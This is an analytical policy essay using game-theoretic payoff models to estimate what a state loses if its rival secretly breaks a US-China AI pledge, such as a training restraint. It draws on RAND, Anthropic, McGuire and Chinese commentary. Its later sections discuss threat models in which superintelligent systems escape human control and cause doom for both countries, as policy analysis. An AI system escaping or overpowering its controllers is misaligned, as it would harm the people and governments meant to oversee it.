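# How much a complying state loses if its rival secretly breaks a US–China AI pledge

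## What it means to be cheated, and how the loss is measured

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have talked on and off about limiting its dangers. These talks may lead to pledges, such as to slow the training of new models or to keep AI away from certain weapons. Each government fears that it will keep a pledge while the other secretly breaks it. The complying state's loss would vary considerably from pledge to pledge, and it is separate from how tempted the other side is to cheat.

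### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China have so far agreed on very little about AI that is precise enough to break. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had met earlier that year with less success. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

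Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Officials held a first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

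During Xi's state visit to Washington that same month, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but did not define an incident. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both agreements from the Chinese side. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

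On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") that the channel needs rules on which events a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports, and in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

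The November round was meant to be more concrete. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account is looser. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and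 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. No separate readout of a November session of the dialogue seems to have appeared.

Four candidate pledges come up in and around these talks:

- a training restraint, meaning a pledge to cap, slow or pause the training of more capable models
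- limits on the help that AI gives with biological weapons
- human control of nuclear launch
- safety testing of advanced models before release

Both presidencies have explicitly agreed only on human control of nuclear launch. Testing is on the agenda as an exchange of practices, which is much weaker than a duty to test. The outcomes the two governments announced in September and November include no limit on training, the pledge that raises the greatest fear of cheating.

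### Four payoffs and three differences

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to state the problem. Suppose that two states have made a pledge and that each can comply or cheat. For either of them there are four possible results:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | R | S |
| State cheats | T | P |

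The letters stand for payoffs, numbers that rank how good each outcome is for a state, counting security, wealth and whatever else it cares about. R is the state's payoff when both sides keep the pledge, P when both break it, T when it cheats and its rival complies, and S when it complies and its rival cheats.

The order of the four numbers determines the type of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above R, R above P, and P above S. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), R is above T and P is above S, so a state wants to comply if it is confident that the other will and to cheat if it is not. In a harmony game, R is above T and S is above P, so complying is the best choice even if the other state cheats.

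These types tell a state what to do. They do not tell it how much is at stake, and for that the sizes of the gaps matter. Three of them do most of the work:

- Temptation is T minus R, the gain from cheating on a rival that complies. When cheating does not pay, it is negative.
- Exposure is P minus S: how much worse off a state is for having complied alone than if it too had broken the pledge.
- Total loss is R minus S, the distance between the working pledge that the state hoped for and what it actually gets.

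Total loss equals exposure plus a remainder, R minus P, which is the value of the pledge itself. That value disappears as soon as the rival cheats, whatever the complying state does. A government deciding whether to comply should therefore look at exposure, the part of the loss it could have avoided by cheating too. Total loss is relevant to how much a working pledge is worth protecting, for instance with inspections.

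The rival's temptation to break the pledge depends on its own payoffs, while the complying state's exposure depends on the complying state's payoffs, so the two need not rise or fall together. A rival might be strongly tempted to break a pledge when doing so would barely hurt the other side, or have little reason to break one when the breach would be ruinous.

### Why secrecy matters

A state that leaves an agreement openly gives the other side the chance to leave too. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it first gave Russia the required six months' notice. In an open exit, the other state's payoff falls from R towards P, because it loses the benefits of the pledge but does not have to go on complying alone.

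Secret cheating keeps the complying state at S, the payoff for complying while the rival cheats, for as long as the secret holds. The state continues to forgo training some models and deploying some systems, and it makes its other plans believing that the rival is doing the same. Its loss depends on when it discovers the cheating relative to the response window, which runs from the start of the cheating to the point at which a response comes too late. A state that finds out early in the window suffers a small part of the loss it is exposed to, while one that finds out after the window has closed suffers all of it.

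Secrecy also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a state cannot punish a violation it has not noticed. Most agreements between great powers depend on that threat, since there is no court to enforce them.

### A model of two countries racing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) puts these ideas into a small model for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The baseline can be read as complying with a pledge to restrain training, and acceleration as cheating, although the model itself contains no pledge. Neither country can see the other's choice or change its own, so the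 model describes cheating that the victim never discovers in time to respond.

Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives A. The other receives a smaller amount B, which reflects what a country can gain by adopting technology that someone else developed. If both race or both are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either races, both suffer a harm c, which covers the misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and conflict between great powers.

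The payoffs are calculated by multiplying each prize by its probability. For example, a country that complies alone gets A with probability x and B otherwise, less the cost c. The table gives all four payoffs, with three sets of invented numbers in which x is always 0.3. The RAND researchers don't estimate any of these values.

| | Formula | A=10, B=2, c=1 | A=10, B=2, c=3 | A=20, B=2, c=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
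| R | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| T | (1−x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| P | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| S | xA + (1−x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Temptation (T−R) | (0.5−x)(A−B) − c | 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Exposure (P−S) | (0.5−x)(A−B) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Total loss (R−S) | (0.5−x)(A−B) + c | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Type of game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Assurance |

Abraham and colleagues use the payoffs to work out when countries will race, which depends on the temptation to do so. If (0.5−x)(A−B) is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is smaller, mutual caution becomes stable. They call this second case a coordination game, which is another name for the assurance game.

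Exposure can be calculated from the same table. It doesn't depend on c, because once the rival is racing, the faithful country bears the shared cost whether or not it races too. Its exposure is the chance of coming first that it loses by complying instead of racing, 0.5−x, multiplied by the value of coming first, A−B.

The type of game shows how tempted the rival is to cheat, but it does not by itself show how much the faithful side loses. Between the first two columns of numbers, c rises from 1 to 3, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where the rival no longer gains by cheating on a faithful partner. If the rival cheats anyway, through misjudgment or because it expects to be cheated itself, the faithful side's exposure is still 1.6, and its total loss rises from 2.6 to 4.6. The last column is also an assurance game, and the exposure there is more than twice that in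 the prisoner's dilemma.

Exposure also determines how much a state must trust its rival before it should comply in an assurance game. Complying and cheating have equal expected payoffs when the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will comply equals, in this model, exposure divided by c. The middle and last sets of numbers both produce assurance games, but a country should comply only if it puts that chance above 53 percent with the middle set and above 90 percent with the last.

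### Many rounds, and what late discovery costs

A race to AGI would take years, and Abraham and colleagues also work out a version with many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and each country collects an interim return on its ordinary progress. Call that return D if both race and E if a country holds back alone. For a country that holds back for the whole race while its rival does not, exposure becomes

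(0.5−x)(A−B) + [p/(1−p)](D−E),

where p/(1−p) is the average number of rounds that pass without AGI. Take the first set of numbers again, set p at 0.9, and suppose that D is greater than E by 0.2. Nine rounds pass on average, and exposure rises from 1.6 to 3.4.

If the faithful country discovers the cheating and starts to race after one round, the same formulas put its exposure at 0.34, a tenth of the full amount. If it does so after five rounds, its exposure is about 1.4. This difference is roughly what separates open withdrawal from cheating that stays hidden. If anything, these figures understate the loss from late discovery, because a real head start would last. In the model, the odds in each round depend only on what the two countries do in that round, so the cheater's head start disappears as soon as the other side begins to race.

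The temptation to cheat also changes, but it depends on different quantities, namely what a country earns in the meantime by racing alone compared with what it earns when both hold back. Over many rounds, the temptation is therefore even less closely related to the complying state's loss.

Discovery also affects the rival's choice. The researchers consider a "grim trigger", an arrangement in which both countries hold back until one races, after which both race permanently. It can sustain caution if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries are better off in the meantime being cautious than racing. The researchers add that punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating.

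### Where the model could mislead

The model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country races or both do, but two reckless programmes may well be more dangerous than one. This is one of a dozen or so listed simplifications, and it affects exposure more than its place on the list suggests. If a single racer brings a cost of 1 and two racers a cost of 3, with A, B and x at 10, 2 and 0.3, P drops to 3 while S stays at 3.4. Exposure is then −0.4, so the complying country is better off not racing, even though its rival still gains 0.6 by cheating. Game theorists call this arrangement chicken. If the two costs rise to 2 and 4, the rival no longer gains by cheating either, which makes it a harmony game.

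Without that change, the model cannot produce a harmony game as long as racing helps a country come first and coming first is better than coming second. Abraham and colleagues think caution is unlikely to make a country faster. They are more open to the idea that the second mover might do better by profiting from the leader's efforts, which would also make exposure negative.

In the model, both countries also have the same payoffs and beliefs. In reality, the United States and China could lose different amounts if cheated under the same pledge, because the country that is ahead gives up something different by holding back than the country that is behind.

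The model also describes a race, so it fits a training restraint reasonably well but the other three pledges poorly. A state that keeps a human in charge of its nuclear weapons is not giving up a prize that only one country can win. Its exposure under that pledge is still P minus S, but those values have to come from what the state would have gained by handing the decision to a machine, not from A, B and x.

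## The view that a cheated state could lose its security

The RAND researchers leave the values in their model unspecified, and people who distrust AI pledges would choose much larger ones than those in the first example. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second only 2, that a country holding back alone has a 10 percent chance of winning, and that racing brings a shared cost of 3. Temptation is then 36.2 and exposure 39.2, compared with 0.6 and 1.6 in the first example. They rise together because temptation equals exposure minus the shared cost. A big enough prize therefore gives the rival a strong reason to cheat and leaves the complying state with nearly everything to lose.

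Many opponents of binding limits on AI have something like this in mind. Their case is strongest against a training restraint.

### From a broken pledge to a lost contest

The case begins with the claim that a lead in AI turns into power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, sets out this claim in detail. China's military already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. *2028* argues that once a model gains a new ability in targeting or hacking, the government that controls it can deploy it in "weeks, not years". Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Better models also bring economic advantages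 by speeding up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials.

The same example shows how much depends on timing. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so the model also helps defenders. Hacking is also an easy case for this view, because it needs little besides software. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained units, and that a higher benchmark score supplies none of these.

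Each state would also have difficulty seeing whether the other complies. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), from a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. The number of parameters, or adjustable values, in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that keeps a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that a country can always accelerate by moving resources away from risk mitigation, which requires no new building that a satellite could photograph.

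The gains then compound, because more computing power lets a lab run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as models do more of the research themselves. By September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this was under way. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) that models double in capability every four months, but he doesn't say by what measure. If his figure is taken literally, a lead of eight months means models four times as capable and a lead of two years means models 64 times as capable, so a complying state that discovers the cheating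 late has far more ground to make up.

The last step in the argument is that the loss may be permanent. If the cheater can use its lead to dominate the other side militarily, discovering the cheating no longer helps. Supporters of the argument disagree more about this step. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". But Anthropic's paper describes a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. In a continuing contest, a country that falls behind can recover, though with some losses. The largest estimates of the loss depend on the disputed claim that a secret lead could be decisive.

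A state that cheats could sabotage its rival as well as speed up its own AI development. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, considers a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but both countries settle on sabotage when the game is played only once. In such a game, a state that complies alone falls behind and also suffers whatever damage its rival inflicts.

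Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each of these makes the competition worse. Repetition can sustain caution in Abraham and colleagues' model, but Root's result suggests that it doesn't do so in every race. Conditions for cooperation appear only in Root's final version, which adds accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

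### What its American supporters would do

McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, wrote before the Beijing summit in May 2026 that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. McGuire concludes that China would refuse any limit that seriously hindered it from catching up, and would probably not comply if it did sign one. McGuire also considers any such agreement impossible to verify.

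McGuire cites as evidence leading Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. After years of fruitless talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing within nine months of that crisis.

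McGuire would first widen the American lead. He estimates that tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking tools could extend it from eight months to 18 or 24, and he thinks talks in the meantime should cover only safety. If China were far behind, he argues, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and it would comply with the agreement for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

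The claim that better models can catch a cheater is hard to reconcile with the claim that verification is impossible, and McGuire doesn't explain how a lead in AI would reveal a hidden training run. A wide lead might also be dangerous in itself, by provoking the pre-emptive strike in Root's model. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before the advantage became durable.

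McGuire mostly gives reasons to expect China to cheat, and says much less about how much the United States would lose if it did. A longer lead would plausibly reduce that loss, since a country two years ahead can be deceived for longer before it falls behind.

R Street is less interested in winning concessions later. It supports regular talks, crisis channels, voluntary norms and even a consensus on military systems that use AI, as long as nobody signs an enforceable limit. Its reasons come from two older treaties. One party openly left a treaty on warships, and another secretly broke a treaty on biological weapons, which R Street considers worse. It also worries that finance ministry officials will want something to show for a summit and will gradually agree to binding commitments.

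R Street would give up the chance of a working pledge (R) to avoid any risk of complying alone (S). Without a pledge, both sides end up near P. That trade makes sense if S is far below P or if a working pledge would be worth little. R Street argues that S is low but says almost nothing about the value of a pledge that both sides kept, so it makes only half of the comparison.

Unlike the other two, Amodei wants AI development to slow down. His essay proposes "pacing", by which he means giving companies enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they are, without halting training. He sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.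 Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei's view of China is close to McGuire's. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, he writes that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He thinks Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and would have military dominance if they got through those risks. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* ("Whether or not AI hits the brakes, China gets dragged in", 2026), a news report by the Chinese outlet Guancha (观察者网), Amodei warned that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States heavily restricted its own AI in the belief that China would do the same, and China did not. Any agreement would therefore need strict verification. Until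 there is such an agreement, Bauschard reports, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

This rule limits the loss. If the United States is eight months ahead and slows by eight months, a rival that ignores the slowdown catches up but does not pull ahead. The limit holds only if the lead is not overestimated. Anthropic's paper puts the lead at "at least several months", and some Chinese estimates are as low as three. A country that slowed by eight months when its true lead was three would end up five months behind, and secret progress by the rival would make the lead look longer than it was.

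The rule also limits what Amodei can achieve without China. He believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, but a lead of eight months is too short for that, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for both, calling for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

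### The Chinese fear of being locked into second place

Some Chinese writers see that combination as a trap. Li Yuhua's article *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), republished by Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares the proposed slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser plotted to have the guest killed. Li argues that if China declines, others will accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety. If it accepts, the rules on model testing, monitoring of computing power and third-party verification may well follow standards American industry has already written, and would restrict China's room to catch up.

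In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes the slowdown in frontier AI that Amodei wants as a cage for China's AI development. Hu accepts that Amodei may sincerely want to reduce the risks, but argues that AI is still tied to geopolitics, so China has to ask how Washington might exploit a slowdown. He describes Chinese models as level with the best American ones or "only three to six months" behind, which would make this an especially bad time for China to stop.

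Other Chinese commentators see a contradiction in Amodei's position. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, says Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which is a fair reason to read the company's advice on export controls carefully. The experts in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, go further, saying that containing China is a shared aim of Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't. The foreign ministry also reacted with irritation to Amodei's essay, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Much of this comes from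 state media or commentators close to them, so it is better evidence of how Beijing presents the issue than of what its leaders privately calculate.

These writers mostly worry that China would do badly even if the United States kept its word, because a freeze preserves the current ranking. In the notation used here, R, the payoff when both sides comply, is low for China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib therefore expect China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

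American cheating would add to that, and China would have reason to fear it. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The United States could therefore hide a forbidden training run in a small fraction of its capacity, and if China discovered the run late, it would have little computing power with which to catch up. But if China would have stayed second in an open race anyway, it gives up less by holding back. How much it stands to lose therefore depends on its chances of catching up without the pledge, which Hu rates far higher than McGuire does.

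### The premises that carry the argument

The American and Chinese versions need much the same things to be true:

- A lead of months in AI gives its holder a large military or economic advantage.
- The leader's gains compound faster than they spread to the other side.
- Cheating stays hidden until the response window has closed.
- The victim cannot recover afterwards.
- The cheater expects to escape most of the harm that its own racing causes.

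The first four determine how much the complying state loses. For example, if a rival could copy the cheater's advances within weeks, or if inspectors usually found a secret project in its first month, the loss would be modest even in a fierce race. The fifth determines whether anyone wants to cheat, but in the RAND model it doesn't change how much the complying state loses.

People also apply the argument too broadly. R Street warns against "enforceable limits on AI" without distinguishing between them, and McGuire doubts that China would keep any agreement on AI safety. Yet McGuire calls the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons "sensible and important", though he considers it "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability in which the two countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI.

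McGuire makes an exception for the nuclear statement because neither country wants what it is giving up, even though the statement contains no inspections and would be about as hard to verify as anything else on the agenda. By that reasoning, difficulty of verification is a serious objection only when keeping a pledge means giving up something valuable, as a training restraint clearly does. McGuire also grants that both countries have an interest in stopping nonstate actors from using AI to build biological weapons, so even on his own account the nuclear pledge may not be the only exception.

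## The view that a disaster would also strike the cheater

Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that the most capable future systems might escape human control, and that an escape would be about as bad for the country that built the system as for its rival. They therefore reject a premise that partly underlies the fear of being cheated, which is that a cheater escapes most of the harm its own racing causes. A government that shared their view would have little reason to break a training restraint, even if nobody found out. Grace writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

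The argument is mainly about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The argument has changed a good deal since researchers first modeled it.

### From a race to a trust dilemma

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams.

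Suppose two teams do not know how capable they are, μ is 1, and enmity (e) is also 1, which means that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both were fully cautious. Halving enmity reduces the risk of disaster to zero. If enmity stays at 1 and the teams learn how capable they are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

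So every team in this model would suffer the disaster in full, and they race anyway. One reason is that, at full enmity, losing is already as bad as a disaster can be, so a team that expects to lose gives up nothing by gambling.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the assumptions used to justify racing. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the country that built it, if it escaped. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for rivals to keep up, and the faster it improved, the less time there would be to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack to stop the project, and that whoever controlled the finished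 system could take power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In their example, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. (The printed table swaps the values of T and S, but the intended order is clear from the text.) Temptation is therefore −8 and exposure only 1. With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to comply, which is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

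That result depends on invented payoffs, and another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In that example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would build. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The examples differ mainly in how bad it is to be the only state that complies.

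### How dangerous AI must be before cheating stops paying

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Papenhausen (2026) works out how large the danger has to be to deter cheating. Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, was answering a post by Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI cannot be controlled the way nuclear weapons have been. A country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but on the view Ash was attacking, building a superintelligence is the same as "firing" it. If one side secretly builds a system that obeys it, the other can no longer retaliate. Ash therefore thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50 percent.

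In Papenhausen's model, winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W. Losing to a rival whose AI stays under control is worth L, a negative number as large as W is positive. If the winner's AI escapes, both sides get D, for doom. The chance of an escape is p. Nothing happens if neither side builds, and each has an even chance of winning if both do. The four payoffs are:

- R = 0
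- T = (1−p)W + pD
- P = pD, because the even chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = (1−p)L + pD

Cheating on a complying rival stops paying when T falls below R, which happens when p|D| is greater than (1−p)W. Rearranged, the condition is

p > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, as Ash supposed. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it. Papenhausen regards the nine-to-one ratio as conservative, because doom means a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction.

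A reader of the post objected that winning could be worth far more than this to the decision-makers. For an ageing leader, superintelligence might mean living more or less forever instead of dying. A larger W raises the threshold, which returns to 50 percent if W equals |D|.

The threshold concerns only the rival's temptation. The table adds the complying state's loss for W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9. Its last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will comply before complying becomes its own better choice.

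| Chance of escape (p) | Temptation (T−R) | Exposure (P−S) | Total loss (R−S) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | cheating always pays |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.4 | cheating always pays |
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 15% | −0.5 | 0.85 | 2.2 | 63% |
| 20% | −1.0 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 44% |
| 50% | −4.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 11% |

As the probability of disaster, p, rises from zero to 20 percent, the rival goes from gaining 1 by cheating to losing 1. The complying state's exposure falls only from 1 to 0.8, and its total loss more than doubles. If the rival cheats anyway, the complying state might be dominated, and it also shares the risk of doom that the rival has created. It is not compensated by the fact that the rival faces the same risk.

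Exposure falls so little because pD appears in both P and S, as the shared cost does in the RAND model. Even a serious danger therefore gives a state little reason to hold back alone. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds a similar trap in a model of competing companies, which race above a certain market size even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

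Ash and Papenhausen are therefore partly talking about different things. Ash's worry about being helpless after a secret breakout concerns S. Papenhausen correctly points out that the threshold does not depend on L, so a worse defeat never turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a worse defeat does make compliance riskier. With p at 20 percent, lowering L from −1 to −5 triples exposure from 0.8 to 2.4 and raises the confidence a state needs from 44 to 71 percent. Papenhausen says verification and assurance would be the hard part of an agreement, and they would be very hard just above the threshold. With p at 12 percent and L at −1, a state would still have to be more than 81 percent sure that its rival would comply.

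### If either programme could cause the disaster

All of this depends on Papenhausen's assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so that only the winner's AI can cause doom. In a reply to a reader, Papenhausen adds that without this assumption the game could become a harmony game over much of the range of p, meaning that a state would do best to hold back even if its rival raced.

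As an illustration, suppose that each side's programme has its own chance p of escaping, and that an escape from either causes doom. If both build, they avoid doom only when both systems stay under control, which has a probability of (1−p)². P therefore becomes (2p − p²)D, and the other three payoffs stay the same. Subtracting S gives

exposure = (1−p)(|L| − p|D|).

With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, this is (1−p)(1 − 9p), which reaches zero when p is one ninth, or about 11 percent. The rival's temptation still reaches zero at 10 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 percent, an assurance game between 10 and about 11 percent, and a harmony game above that. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game is an assurance game only when p is between 1 and 1.01 percent.

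At p = 20 percent, exposure is now −0.64. Under these assumptions, a state that knew its rival was cheating would still do better to keep the pledge and not build, because a second programme would nearly double the chance of doom. But being cheated would still be a calamity for that state, with a total loss of 2.6, because S has not changed.

How far this applies depends on whether the runner-up would finish its system. If the runner-up's escaped system is only half as likely to cause doom as the winner's, the harmony game begins at 22 percent.

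*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game about letting AI improve itself. Going ahead brings a country a benefit of 1 and imposes a harm r on both countries. If a second programme adds as much harm as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is 0.75, but when r is 1.5 each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If the second programme adds no harm, the game is a stag hunt when r is 1.5.

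The harmony game can also arise without two separate chances of disaster. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a state that pauses becomes slower but can still finish first, and if it does, its system is safe. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of a catastrophe even while the other side races. A racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The harm from losing control, C, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

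Roussel and colleagues derive the values of C at which each state would change its choice. Suppose the two states are exactly level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on the model's scale). By their formulas, once C reaches about 1.6, each state should pause if its rival does, but neither should pause alone until C reaches about 8.9. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would win.

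Leading and trailing states respond differently to the same danger. In the same low-uncertainty case, a leader that would win nine times out of ten if both sides behaved alike pauses once C reaches about 1, whatever the other side does. The trailing state keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion". If the United States is ahead, as Anthropic and McGuire believe, China would have to fear loss of control considerably more than the United States does before that fear alone made it keep a pledge.

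### When the danger fails to deter

A government decides whether to cheat based on the danger it perceives, but its rival's loss depends on the actual danger. Suppose the true chance of escape is 20 percent but the cheater's leaders believe it is 5 percent. In Papenhausen's original model, they would expect cheating to gain them 0.5, when it would actually lose them 1. The victim's exposure would be 0.8 and its total loss 2.6, so the most damaging violation here comes from a state that does not believe the argument.

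In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They add that even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may settle the outcome for everyone. Neither point shows what American and Chinese leaders actually think about the risk. Papenhausen's evidence is mostly about the heads of Western AI companies, who would not decide whether to keep a treaty.

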